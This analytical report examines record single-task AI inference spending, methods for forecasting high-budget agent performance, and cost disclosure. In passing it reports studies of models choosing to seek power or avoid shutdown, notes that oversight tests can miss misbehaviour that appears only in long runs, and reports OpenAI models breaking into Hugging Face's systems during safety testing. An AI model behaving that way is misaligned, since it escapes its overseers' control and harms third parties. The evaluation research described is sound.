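A buyer with a fixed budget eventually catches up with richer buyers on the chance of solving a given problem, because that chance cannot exceed 100%. A richer buyer could stay ahead indefinitely on the length of the longest task an agent can complete, which has no such limit. Similarly, cheaper systems will eventually be able to break into a particular network, but the number of networks someone can attack in a day keeps growing with the budget. Fogelson and colleagues add that even when the gap eventually closes, it usually widens first, and closing it may take a long time.

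Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers should use their head start to build defences, such as tools that detect attacks automatically. The lead time indicates how long they would have to build them.

### What limits the record

What a run spends on output tokens is the product of four quantities:

spending = agents × tokens per second × seconds × price per token.

Someone who wants to spend more on the same model has to use more agents or let them run for longer.

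The supply of chips limits the number of agents, but the record is far below that limit. At the end of 2025, the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips supplied roughly 40% of AI computing power. Epoch AI estimated that they could have generated 20 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, if each request contained 8,000 tokens of text, or 500 million if each contained 128,000. The Navier–Stokes agents together generated about 410,000 tokens a second. A single rack of 72 chips could have generated almost that many with the shorter requests, while the longer ones would have required about 40 racks.

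OpenAI's model probably needed more computing per token than Kimi K2.6. GPT-6 Astra's tokens cost 12.5 times as much as Kimi's. If the computing differed by the same ratio, the run would have needed about 500 racks, still only about 1% of the 48,000 that Nvidia had sold.

Capacity is also growing quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that the capacity to run agents has grown faster, by 4.6-fold in a year. If the record run always took the same share of that capacity, its token count would also grow 4.6-fold a year.

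Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run enough top-tier agents to match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Because agents work around the clock, this would take about 33 to 167 million agents running at once. Even 1% of them would be 33 to 167 times the number that worked on Navier–Stokes.

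But these chips have other uses. In May 2026, Epoch AI projected that the supply of inference for a model of fixed size would grow 3.4-fold a year, while demand, by its rough measures, was growing about tenfold a year. If demand does exceed supply, a developer that uses a million agents on one theorem will have to turn away paying customers.

Time is a tighter constraint because each agent writes at a limited speed. At the Navier–Stokes average of 41 tokens a second, one agent writes about 106 million tokens in 30 days, which cost $5,300 at Astra's price. Spending $10 million on output in a month therefore takes about 1,900 agents, and spending $1 billion takes about 190,000. No buyer could spend that much on a task that one agent must do from beginning to end.

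How far extra agents help depends on how well the work divides. Amdahl's law, a standard result about parallel computing, says that if a share s of the work must happen in sequence, N workers can speed it up by a factor of at most

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

If 1% of the work on a proof must be done in sequence, 100 agents can finish it up to 50 times faster than one agent, and 10,000 agents up to 99 times faster, so 100 times as many agents only about doubles the speed. Independent attempts can all run in parallel, but they waste effort by repeating each other's mistakes. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the work on Navier–Stokes was more like a partly sequential proof or a set of independent attempts, so it is unclear whether a million agents would have achieved much more than 10,000 did.

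The last constraint is that a buyer can usually wait for prices to fall. Postponing a $6.5 million run by three months would save about $3 million at Roodman's average rate, or $4.3 million at the faster rate for new results. Running early makes sense only for a buyer who would lose more than that from a three-month delay. The $1 million Clay prize alone would not have justified the expense, but OpenAI believed that someone else was about to publish.

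### Developers, customers and states

Developers can set a record most easily because they pay the cost of running the chips instead of the list price, and they can use models that nobody else has. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its annual spending is growing fourfold a year. That is about $110 million a day, so the Navier–Stokes estimate of $6.5 million equals less than an hour and a half of spending. A tenth of the quarter's spending would be about $1 billion, or about 150 times that estimate. This is a plausible ceiling for a developer that cared about one problem above almost everything else. A run that size would have a lead time of 6.7 years if costs fell tenfold a year.

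Developers are also becoming accustomed to using their own agents heavily. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson values use by OpenAI's researchers at public prices. This growth can't last, since doubling every month for a year would mean a 4,000-fold increase. The figures also cover many separate tasks, so they are better evidence of willingness to spend on agents in general than on any single problem.

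Some outside customers already buy enough inference to match the record, but they spread it over everyday work. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, counting both input and output. If the Navier–Stokes agents read 14 tokens for each one they wrote, as the C compiler agents did, Meta's total was about 30 times theirs. A hundred engineers with Apple's $300 daily limit could spend $630,000 in a month of 21 working days. They would rarely have reason to put it all into one task, because a commercial result must be worth more than it costs and be cheaper than hiring people.

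A state could easily spend more than $10 million on a single goal, but not every state could get the chips or the model. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. A state without access to the best closed models would have to steal one or use an open one. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber skills. If prices fall 13-fold a year, a state using an open model would pay roughly four times as much as a leading developer for the same result, provided the open model can achieve it.

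For some purposes, states need far less than that sum. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A state that wanted many such attacks would do better to pay for thousands of cheap runs than for one record-breaking run.

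## Predicting high-budget performance from cheaper runs

A forecaster who relies on record spending has to wait until somebody spends the money. The main alternative is to measure a model's success at several small budgets and extrapolate to larger ones. Noam Brown recommends this for safety evaluations, where money is limited. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapidly rising compute costs are putting financial pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models. AISI says it is developing methods to forecast high-budget performance from cheaper runs, but it still lists whether this is possible as an open question.

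Predicting performance at Brown's $10 million from a $100 evaluation requires extrapolating across five orders of magnitude. The longest forecasts that researchers have checked against real data span about three, and they are for many short attempts rather than one long run.

### Recording when each run succeeds

The evaluator gives each run a generous token cap and records how many tokens the model had used when it first succeeded. One set of runs then gives the success rate at every smaller budget, which is the share of runs that succeeded within that budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) does this for security agents. This method can't measure success rates at budgets above the cap. DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to gain almost nothing from larger budgets on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but its runs had a low cap, so they provided little evidence about performance at high budgets.

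A run that hits its cap without success is "censored". It would have needed more tokens than the cap, but nobody knows how many more. In a hypothetical set of ten runs, two succeed at 1 million tokens, the evaluator stops four at 2 million, and two of the remaining four succeed by 10 million. Counting the stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 40%, which is too low, while leaving them out gives four out of six, or 67%, which is too high. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool in medical statistics, multiplies the failure rates of the runs still going at each stage. Eight of the ten runs failed at 1 million tokens, and half of the four that continued past 2 million also failed, so the estimated failure rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the success rate is 60%.

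This is correct only if the stopped runs were as likely to succeed as the others, which isn't the case when an evaluator stops the runs that look hopeless. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, avoid this problem by choosing at random which stopped runs to continue. If each has a one-in-four chance of continuing, each one that continues counts four times. They use the results to predict, before a task starts, an upper limit on how many interactions the agent will need. In tests that included software engineering, these limits were tighter than those from a simpler weighting method and held about as often as intended.

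Not every failed run is censored. Most failed runs in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment ended because the model was repeating itself. Treating these runs as censored assumes that they would have gone on to succeed as often as the others. Counting them as failures at every larger budget is safer, unless the evaluator plans to use a scaffold that helps the model stop repeating itself and continue the task.

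### Three curves through the same points

The next step is to fit a curve to the success rates. Let S be the success rate in per cent and t the number of tokens per task. Forecasters commonly use one of three forms:

- Logarithmic: S = a + b log₁₀ t. Each tenfold increase in budget adds the same number of points.
- Power law: 100 − S = A t^(−b). Each tenfold increase removes the same share of the remaining failures.
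- Logistic in the logarithm of the budget, or "log-sigmoid": S = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β). The curve levels off at S_max and reaches half that height at t_mid, and β sets how steep it is.

Suppose a model solves 5% of tasks with 100,000 tokens, 20% with 1 million and 35% with 10 million. All three forms fit well:

| Tokens per task | Logarithmic | Power law | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
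| 1 million | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| 10 million | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 100 million | 50% | 46% | 39% |
| 1 billion | 65% | 56% | 40% |

The logarithmic curve here is 5 + 15 log₁₀(t/10⁵). The power law has an exponent of 0.082, and the log-sigmoid has a ceiling of 40%, a midpoint of 1 million tokens and a β of 0.845. Between 100,000 and 10 million tokens, the three are never more than 3 points apart. With 100 tasks and one run of each, the sampling error on the middle measurement is 4 points, so the evaluator couldn't tell which curve was right. At a billion tokens, they differ by up to 25 points. The logarithmic curve must fail at some point, since it passes 100% at about 215 billion tokens, not far above the 130 billion that the Navier–Stokes agents wrote.

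The evaluator can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a random set of tasks from the original ones, with repeats allowed, and refitting the curve. The spread of the results shows how much the forecast depends on which tasks were in the test. It doesn't include the error from choosing the wrong form for the curve, which is probably larger in this example, so the forecast should give a range at least as wide as 40% to 65%. The evaluator should also leave out the result at the largest measured budget, predict it from the others, and report how far off the prediction was.

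*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed team, compares these forms on real agents. Five models worked on 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields, with three 12-hour runs per task. The log-sigmoid fit the average scores with an error of 0.39 points, compared with 0.72 for the logarithmic form. But three other S-shaped curves had errors of 0.40, so it is hard to tell from the data which curve is right, and the curves could level off at different heights.

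The team also fitted the log-sigmoid to the first 6.5 hours and forecast the rest with an error below 1 point for all five models. This is encouraging, but the forecast covers less than one doubling of the running time, while going from 10 million tokens to a billion takes more than six doublings.

### Averages and single tasks

*EdgeBench*'s smooth curves are averages over many tasks. Individual tasks show long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and setbacks, and the error of the fit shrinks steadily as the team averages over more tasks. Record spending is on single tasks, for which forecasts are much less accurate.

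*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict the rest of a process from its beginning. The best models predicted the loss curves of training runs well, but their forecasts for a single run by a research agent were no better than assuming that its score would stay the same. Given all the runs on each task together, they ranked tasks fairly well by how much improvement was still to come, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Such a ranking could help a buyer decide which task deserves a large budget, but it wouldn't predict what the money would achieve.

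The slope of an agent's curve can also change partway. *When Agents Slow Down* measured this for the model Kimi K2.7 on a shape-packing puzzle. Continuing a session helped more than starting a new one up to about 38 million tokens, and less after that. Three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat one long session by 264 Elo points, equivalent to winning 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short ones by 355 points. Extrapolating from the early slope of a single session would therefore have overestimated its later gains. Extrapolating from its late slope would have underestimated the performance possible with 100 million tokens, because splitting them across three sessions worked better.

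The turning point for this puzzle didn't match the one for the benchmark it came from, so an evaluator can't infer a single task's turning point from a pooled curve. One possible explanation is that an agent commits early to an approach and becomes less likely to abandon it as the run continues. If so, the turning point would depend on how many plausible approaches a task offers.

### Forecasting rare successes

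Schaeffer and colleagues showed that, for independent repeated attempts, the growth of coverage depends on how many problems have success rates close to zero. A forecaster can therefore estimate the distribution of success rates across problems and calculate coverage from it, instead of fitting a curve to the totals. On synthetic data with a known power law, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of ordinary regression.

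The problems that matter most for this prediction are those the model rarely solves, and a small sample can't show how rarely it solves them. If a model fails all 100 attempts at each of 40 problems, its success rate on them could be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, since at either rate it would probably fail all 4,000 attempts. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it would solve about 25 of the 40 at the first rate and probably none at the second.

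Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, checked forecasts against 10,000 real attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems per dataset. The datasets covered mathematics, programming and harmful requests. Their method assumes that success rates follow a beta distribution, whose density near zero is proportional to p^(α−1). It chooses the two parameters, α and β, that make the observed numbers of successes most likely. The predicted coverage after k attempts is then

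1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. For large k, the failure rate falls as k^(−α), which is the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues derived.

When the team used 1 to 100 attempts per problem to predict coverage after up to 1,000, this method was more accurate than the others. Regression sometimes predicted success rates above 100%, and the method of Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated them for large numbers of attempts. The more accurate method still has two limits that matter for record spending. Success rates below about 1 in 10,000 can't be estimated precisely from the data, and the formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't apply to an agent that learns from feedback.

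In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer who tries a few hundred requests can predict how effective the most effective of tens of thousands would be. They used extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions. They then calculated the probability p that each request would produce a particular harmful answer from each of four versions of Claude. They could measure this probability even when the model almost always refused.

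They convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of requests, n. The line implies that −ln p for the most effective request shrinks as a power of n. Suppose the best of 100 requests works once in 10⁶ tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10⁴. The exponent on the 10 falls by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in n, the best of 10,000 requests will work about once in 460 tries, and the best of 100,000 about once in 60.

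The team's forecasts for 90,000 requests, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler fit.

This method would be hard to apply to an unsolved problem, such as a proof nobody has found, because Jones and colleagues had to know the answer to calculate its tiny probability. In a smaller test, they estimated the probabilities by repeated sampling instead, and correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the best request would work more than half the time.

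| Forecast | How far ahead | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| *EdgeBench*: average score on 134 tasks | From 6.5 to 12 hours | Error below 1 point |
| Zhao and colleagues: one research-agent run | From its early part to its end | No better than its latest score |
| Kazdan and colleagues: coverage over a set of problems | From 1–100 attempts each to as many as 1,000 | Closest of the methods compared |
| Jones and colleagues: the most effective request | 10 to 900 times as many requests | Within a factor of ten 72% of the time |

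### How large the small budgets must be

A projection needs measurements at budgets large enough to show the shape of the curve. AISI's "minimum informative budget" is an attempt to define how large. The test would be whether a model's reach has stopped rising as the budget grows. If it has, a low score probably means that the model can't do the remaining tasks with that scaffold. If it is still rising, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

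The check needs a lot of data. McFadyen and colleagues set the plateau threshold at one point per tenfold increase in budget, measured over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs at each, one new success in that doubling corresponds to 0.7 points per tenfold increase and two correspond to 1.3, so a single run out of 500 can determine whether the curve counts as level. With the 12 FrontierMath problems, one new success corresponds to 5.5 points, so a curve counts as level only if the last doubling produced no new successes.

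A curve can also level off and rise again. No model completed AISI's cyber range The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who counted only full completions at 1, 3 and 10 million tokens would have seen a flat curve at zero.

### Where projection fails

After three zeros like these, success could come at 30 million tokens, at 30 billion or never. Partial credit helps somewhat because it measures progress through the range's steps at budgets too small to complete them all, but it can't measure how hard the last steps are. An evaluator could instead estimate the necessary budget from how long the task would take a person, but for a week's work, the estimates from AISI's fitted relationship and its rule of thumb can differ 25-fold.

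Groups of agents are a separate difficulty, because they may not behave like a single agent with more tokens. *Avalon-M1* (2026) compared single agents with organisations in which a chief agent hires others, using 49 *EdgeBench* tasks. The single agent led for roughly the first 24 minutes, and then the best-performing organisation overtook it. Adding agents didn't reliably help, since an organisation with eight hires kept pace with the single agent throughout and finished just below it. The final differences were small, but a 20-minute test would have wrongly favoured the single agent over the best organisation. Projecting from one agent to the 10,000 that worked on Navier–Stokes would be much riskier, because those agents also exchanged results.

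Misbehaviour in long runs may be the hardest to predict. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, using 100,000 sets of developer instructions. Their average error was 0.05 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. But the models were answering multiple-choice questions, so they had no opportunity to develop a plan over days.

If an agent has a constant 1% chance of misbehaving each hour, a hundred one-hour tests together have the same 63% chance of revealing it as one 100-hour run. If it misbehaves only after it has been stuck for two days, or after a summary of its earlier work has dropped an important instruction, the short tests will not reveal it, and no statistical method can recover it from their results, because they end before those conditions can arise.

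### What a real high-budget run adds

Evaluators can use a large run to test whether the curve has the right form. In the worked example, if the same 100 tasks were run with 100 million tokens each, the success rate would be about 50% under the logarithmic form and 39% under the log-sigmoid. That difference is roughly twice the sampling error. The test would cost about $8,500, based on AISI's cost of about $85 per 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator could therefore rule out some forecasts for a billion tokens without paying for a billion-token run.

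For this to be a fair test, the evaluator should publish the forecast first and choose the tasks in advance, preferably at random. If people spend large sums only on tasks that already look promising, their successes will make larger budgets seem more useful than they are. Failures are informative when there is a forecast to compare them with. If a curve gives each of three independent runs an 80% chance of success and all three fail, the curve is probably wrong, because three failures would happen less than 1% of the time if it were right.

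A real run also produces something people can examine, such as a proof, a working attack or a record of how the agents divided the work. Readers can't tell from a projected success rate of 60% whether the successes would come from a new idea or a flaw in the test. For dangerous capabilities, the source of the successes may matter more than the exact rate.

But a large run can itself do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing, according to Axios. An evaluator who gives an agent far more time and tokens than anyone has before should expect it to find weaknesses in the test environment that agents missed in shorter runs, and should strengthen containment before starting.

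## Where the data on extreme spending come from

Testing a forecast against real high-budget runs, or even knowing the current record, requires finding out that a run took place and what it cost. Most of the available sources exist for other purposes, so each covers only part of what a forecaster needs.

| Source | What it shows | Unit | How often | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' announcements | Selected results | Tokens, dollars or hours | Irregularly | Failures and full costs |
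| System cards | Tests of a new model's abilities and risks | Mostly scores | With major releases | Long runs on open problems |
| Leaderboards with costs | Score and cost on a fixed benchmark | List-price dollars | As new models appear | Runs above the leaderboard's limits |
| Epoch AI's datasets | Prices, chips and benchmark results | Dollars, tokens, computing power | Regularly | Most runs by other organisations |
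| AISI and METR reports | Scores at several budgets | Tokens and dollars | Several times a year | Budgets above about $10,000 |
| Research papers | Token use in one experiment | Tokens | Once per paper | Unreleased models |
| Company filings | Total spending on computing | Dollars | Usually quarterly | Individual tasks |
| Providers' own logs | Every request | Tokens or chip-hours | Continuously | Outsiders can't see them |

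Data on the largest sums come mainly from developers' announcements, which are often unclear about what the money bought. According to Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Anthropic reported in late July 2026 that it had used $100,000 of tokens to look for cryptographic weaknesses with Claude Mythos Preview. If that was one task, it cost five times as much as the C compiler and held the record until Navier–Stokes. If the sum covered searches for several unrelated weaknesses, each search may have cost too little to set a record.

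Leaderboards make costs easier to compare, but they tend to hide the most expensive runs. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, from researchers at Princeton University, both report what it costs to run a model through a set of tests. When the Princeton team introduced its leaderboard in October 2025, it had made 21,730 runs for about $40,000, an average of less than $2 each. A forecaster can't work out the cost of the most expensive run from that average. A cost limit like ARC Prize's excludes the most expensive runs altogether.

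Epoch AI, AISI and METR provide better evidence on how results depend on the budget, because they choose the tasks in advance and report failures. But they have much less money than developers, as do academic researchers. METR's limit of $10,000 per run is 1/650 of the Navier–Stokes estimate.

Company filings report totals too large to reveal spending on a single task. The Navier–Stokes estimate is less than a tenth of 1% of what Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a quarter, so a company of that size could set a new record every week without visibly changing its accounts.

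### What providers could publish

The companies that sell access to models have the most complete data. They log the tokens in each request and know which account sent it. But they may not know which requests belong to one task, since a customer can work on several tasks through one account or divide a task among several accounts. A cloud company that rents out chips has even less data, because a customer who runs an open-weight model on them buys chip-hours instead of tokens.

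Providers have released only fragments of this information. *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (The News International, 2026) reports that OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents use more than $7,000 worth of tokens a day. At that rate, a user would exceed the cost of the C compiler in three days. If even one of them spent those days on a single task, ordinary internal spending has since passed February's record without being announced.

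Providers have good reasons to keep customers' records private, but they could publish counts without naming anyone. For example, each could report every quarter how many projects had used more than $100,000, $1 million and $10 million of inference. These counts would not reveal what the projects achieved, but they would show whether the largest publicly reported expenditure was close to the true maximum.

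None of the sources in the table is a running list of the largest single-task expenditures. Someone may keep such a list, but the best-known collections cover models, benchmarks, chips or companies, so a forecaster has to compile one from separate announcements.

The two laws that set the best-known training-compute thresholds do little to fill this gap. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the computing they used for training and show the AI Office that documentation on request. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. An expensive internal run might appear in such a summary if it revealed a dangerous capability, but neither duty specifically requires developers to publish what one task cost. A regulator could demand the figure during an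 investigation, though it would probably keep the answer confidential.

### What mathematicians asked for

The most specific request for disclosure came from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Its nine members include the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about setting up an external advisory board, but they formed an independent group instead. Members accept no payment for the work.

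On 29 September 2026, the group published its recommendations, after more than 600 people had replied to its survey. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks developers to publish five things with each result:

- the name of the model
- the prompts
- a summary of the model's reasoning
- the time taken
- the estimated cost of the computation.

A developer that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and say how many others of comparable difficulty its models failed to solve. This may be the most valuable information for forecasters, because they could use it to estimate a success rate.

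The recommendations still leave large gaps. AGMAI requests costs only for results that the people who prompted the AI don't understand. If a mathematician fully understands a paper, the group recommends the usual preprint, peer review and talks, which seldom include computing costs, so a $10 million proof could meet the recommendations without disclosing what it cost. AGMAI also doesn't specify whether the cost should include failed attempts, or whether developers should calculate it from list prices or from what they paid.

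A weaker norm applies to individual researchers. The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* describes recommendations that researchers disclose their use of AI tools and take responsibility for the correctness of their results. Such a disclosure would help someone find AI-assisted work, but it could read the same whether a proof used $20 of inference or $2 million.

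### What OpenAI and others disclosed

OpenAI released 372 families of results a week after the recommendations. OpenAI wrote that it had drawn on the recommendations, and the release partly followed several of them.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | "Internal frontier model" |
| Prompts and summaries of reasoning for each result | Ten results |
| Time taken and estimated cost | Equivalent hours of ChatGPT Pro, about three for the average result |
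| Number of failures | About 4,000 problems attempted |
| A repository that no AI developer controls | OpenAI's own repository on the site GitHub |
| Formal proofs where possible | Lean proofs for 42% of results after four days |

OpenAI is still looking for a repository run by the mathematical community. It rejected the group's most basic request, to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. TechSpot quotes the company defending such tests as a way to develop tools for science faster. If OpenAI had agreed, there might have been fewer results to record, but anyone could have repeated the runs and measured their cost.

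Reporting the total number of problems was an improvement on the August announcement, which covered only successes. But compute was reported in hours of ChatGPT Pro, which have no fixed number of tokens, so outsiders could estimate the token count only to within a factor of 20. This was less precise than the Navier–Stokes disclosure a month earlier, in which OpenAI gave the number of output tokens.

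In just over two months, the company described its spending in dollars calculated at another model's prices, in output tokens, and in hours of a consumer service. Each measure may have been reasonable for its audience, but the differences make it hard to tell even whether an average result in October cost more or less than one in August.

Anthropic disclosed even less about the Riemann proof, for which Alpöge's announcement gave no computing figure in any unit.

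### A record that others can use

A useful record has enough detail for someone else to recalculate the cost and judge whether a similar run would succeed. The table below lists twelve fields, with the Navier–Stokes run and the C compiler as examples.

| Field | C compiler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a C compiler that can build Linux | Settle whether smooth fluid motion can break down |
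| Date | Published February 2026 | 1–5 September 2026 |
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Unnamed internal OpenAI model, updated during the run |
| Tokens | 2 billion input, 140 million output | Input undisclosed, about 130 billion output |
| Agents | 16 | About 10,000 in the successful group |
| Hours | Two weeks of clock time | 88, plus 17 for the Lean proof |
| Cost and price basis | Just under $20,000 at list prices | $6.5 million for output alone, at GPT-6 Astra's list price |
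| Failed attempts | Failed sessions included; trials with earlier models apparently left out | Unclear whether the total includes every group; other problems listed separately |
| Human help | Carlini built and adjusted the tests | Staff moved agents, shared ideas between groups and supplied the Euler proof |
| Verifier | Test suites and an existing compiler | Lean |
| Outcome | Working compiler with known gaps | Complete proof; eligibility for the prize disputed |
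| Confidence in the cost | High | Low; other estimates exceed $40 million |

The cheaper project is much more fully documented. One person ran it with a commercially available model and described it in detail. For Navier–Stokes, the most useful missing figure is the number of input tokens, which would show whether the list-price cost is closer to $6.5 million or $40 million.

That sixfold range has a modest effect on forecasts. If prices fall tenfold a year, it changes the estimated lead time by ln(40/6.5) / ln(10) = 0.8 years, or about nine and a half months. A rough cost is therefore worth recording, as long as the entry includes the range. A missing entry does more harm, because forecasters can't estimate a range for a run they don't know about.

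Some entries need extra fields, such as the number of messages between agents. OpenAI counted 2.7 million on Navier–Stokes, or one for every 48,000 output tokens, compared with one for every 77,000 on everything else it tried. If other developers published the same count, readers could roughly judge how much a result depended on agents working together. For ordinary work, an estimate of how long a skilled person would need is also important, though nobody can give a meaningful one for a problem that had been open for decades.

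Developers could publish these fields in a small data file with each result. AGMAI already suggests machine-readable metadata to link written proofs to their formal versions, so adding the cost would take little work.

### Failures and secret runs

Developers have an incentive to announce successes but not failures. AGMAI warns them against using mathematical results to market their models. A developer that wants its model to look efficient can also truthfully report only the tokens in successful solutions. Both practices make large budgets look more productive than they are.

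The published record may also be too low because some failures go unreported. If a company spent $50 million on a problem in 2026 and made no progress, the true record would be about eight times the Navier–Stokes estimate. Forecasters could learn a great deal from that failure about where performance levels off, but companies have the least reason to publish such results.

Secrecy about successes causes delays as well. Suppose that runs larger than the known record take place λ times a year, at random, and that a share q of them becomes public soon afterwards. The average wait for the first public one is then

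1 / (λ × q) years.

With four such runs a year, the wait is three months if companies announce them all, but 15 months if they announce one in five. That is longer than the 14 months it took before o3-preview's score on ARC-AGI-1 could be matched for $3 a puzzle. The real values of λ and q are unknown, but an indicator this late could miss the whole period when a capability was possible but expensive.

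q is probably even lower for dangerous capabilities. A state that used $10 million of inference to break into a network would be unlikely to announce it, and a responsible evaluator might withhold the details of a successful test. Mathematics is overrepresented in the public record partly because proofs are impressive and usually safe to publish.

### Prices and cached tokens

List prices can overstate what a run cost the developer, by an amount that depends on how the chips would otherwise have been used. If they would have been idle, the run cost little more than the electricity. If the developer had to turn away customers, it also lost their payments, so the list price is a reasonable estimate of the true cost. Demand for inference seems to be growing faster than supply, so the second case may be more common than it used to be. Records should still include token counts so that others can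 apply a different price.

Input tokens are harder to interpret because a simple count includes the same text repeatedly. At each step, an agent's software typically sends the model the whole conversation so far. The provider can save its earlier work on the repeated part (called caching) and charge much less for it.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation. The first request contains 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the last 200,000. The total is

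2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million input tokens,

although the conversation contains only 200,000 different ones. If new input costs $5 per million tokens and cached input $0.50, the bill for input is $5.95. Someone who knew only the total and applied the full price would estimate $50.50, more than eight times too much. Records should therefore list new and cached input separately.

Caching makes long runs look especially large. In this example, an agent that took 1,000 steps would add ten times as much text, but its input count would be almost 100 times as high, at about 1 billion tokens. In practice, compaction slows this growth. Two agents that do the same work can still have very different totals if one compacts its memory more often.

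If every published cost were three times the true one, the record would be too high but its growth rate would be right. The growth rate is less reliable when published costs include different things. The $20,000 for the C compiler includes input tokens, but the $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes does not, so the 325-fold rise between February and September is not a like-for-like comparison. Output token counts, which are available for both, rose about 930-fold.

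## Whether the largest expenditure forecasts better than other indicators

Even with complete and consistent data, record spending would be a useful indicator only if it led to better forecasts than simpler methods, such as extending the trend in benchmark scores.

### What a fair test would need

To find out, a forecaster would have to:

- name the capabilities in advance, with a rule for deciding when an AI has achieved each one
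- date the spending before the result
- include failures, both expensive runs that produced nothing and capabilities that never arrived
- compare the forecasts with others, made on the same day, that ignore spending.

The hardest part is establishing when the money was spent, because developers usually disclose the cost of a run together with its result, if at all. To establish the date, a developer could deposit a sealed note of the task, model and budget with an outside body before starting a large run.

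Nobody appears to have tested whether the largest expenditure forecasts better than other indicators. In a test on 20 capabilities, the spending-based forecast would have to be closer to the true date than the rival forecast on at least 15 to be convincing. If each forecast were equally likely to be closer, that would happen only 2% of the time.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) is the closest existing work, but it does not include spending. It tested six forecasting methods by making forecasts from older data and checking them against newer data, using 38 language models and six benchmarks. The most accurate method used a model's release date to predict a summary of its scores on several benchmarks, then used that summary to predict its score on the benchmark in question. The root-mean-square error was 8.2 percentage points, compared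 with 10.5 when the same method used training compute instead of release date.

Researchers could test record spending as an indicator by adding it to the release-date method and checking whether the error falls below 8.2 points. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they ignored inference scaling, so there may be room for improvement. But some of their test periods lasted only two months, and an average benchmark score is much easier to predict than the first demonstration of a capability.

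Scarce data would also be a problem. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public records for 62 AI systems and found that only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. None of the closed models from 2026 had a compute estimate. Published costs of single large runs are even rarer.

The known cases cannot replace a test of this indicator. Among well-known first demonstrations in games, puzzles and software, six of the eight clear cases were expensive at first. If people were four times as likely to notice an expensive success as a cheap one, a true share of 43% would be enough to produce that result. The cases therefore show that expensive successes sometimes come first, but not how often. They also do not show whether growth in the record expenditure predicts when a new capability will arrive.

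### How a maximum behaves

The largest value in a sample tends to rise as the sample grows, even if nothing else changes. Suppose the cost of tasks follows a Pareto distribution, which often fits quantities such as wealth, where a few values are far larger than the rest. The share of tasks that cost more than x is then

P(cost > x) = (m/x)^α,

where m is the smallest cost and α is the tail exponent. A lower α means more very expensive tasks. The largest of n independent tasks costs less than x only if all n do, which has a probability of (1 − (m/x)^α)^n. Setting this to one half gives the median of the maximum, which for large n is about

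m × (n / ln 2)^(1/α).

If α is 1.5, having ten times as many tasks multiplies this typical maximum by 10^(1/1.5), or about 4.6. If the smallest cost is $100, the average task costs $300 regardless of the number of tasks, but the typical maximum rises from $59,000 among 10,000 tasks to $275,000 among 100,000.

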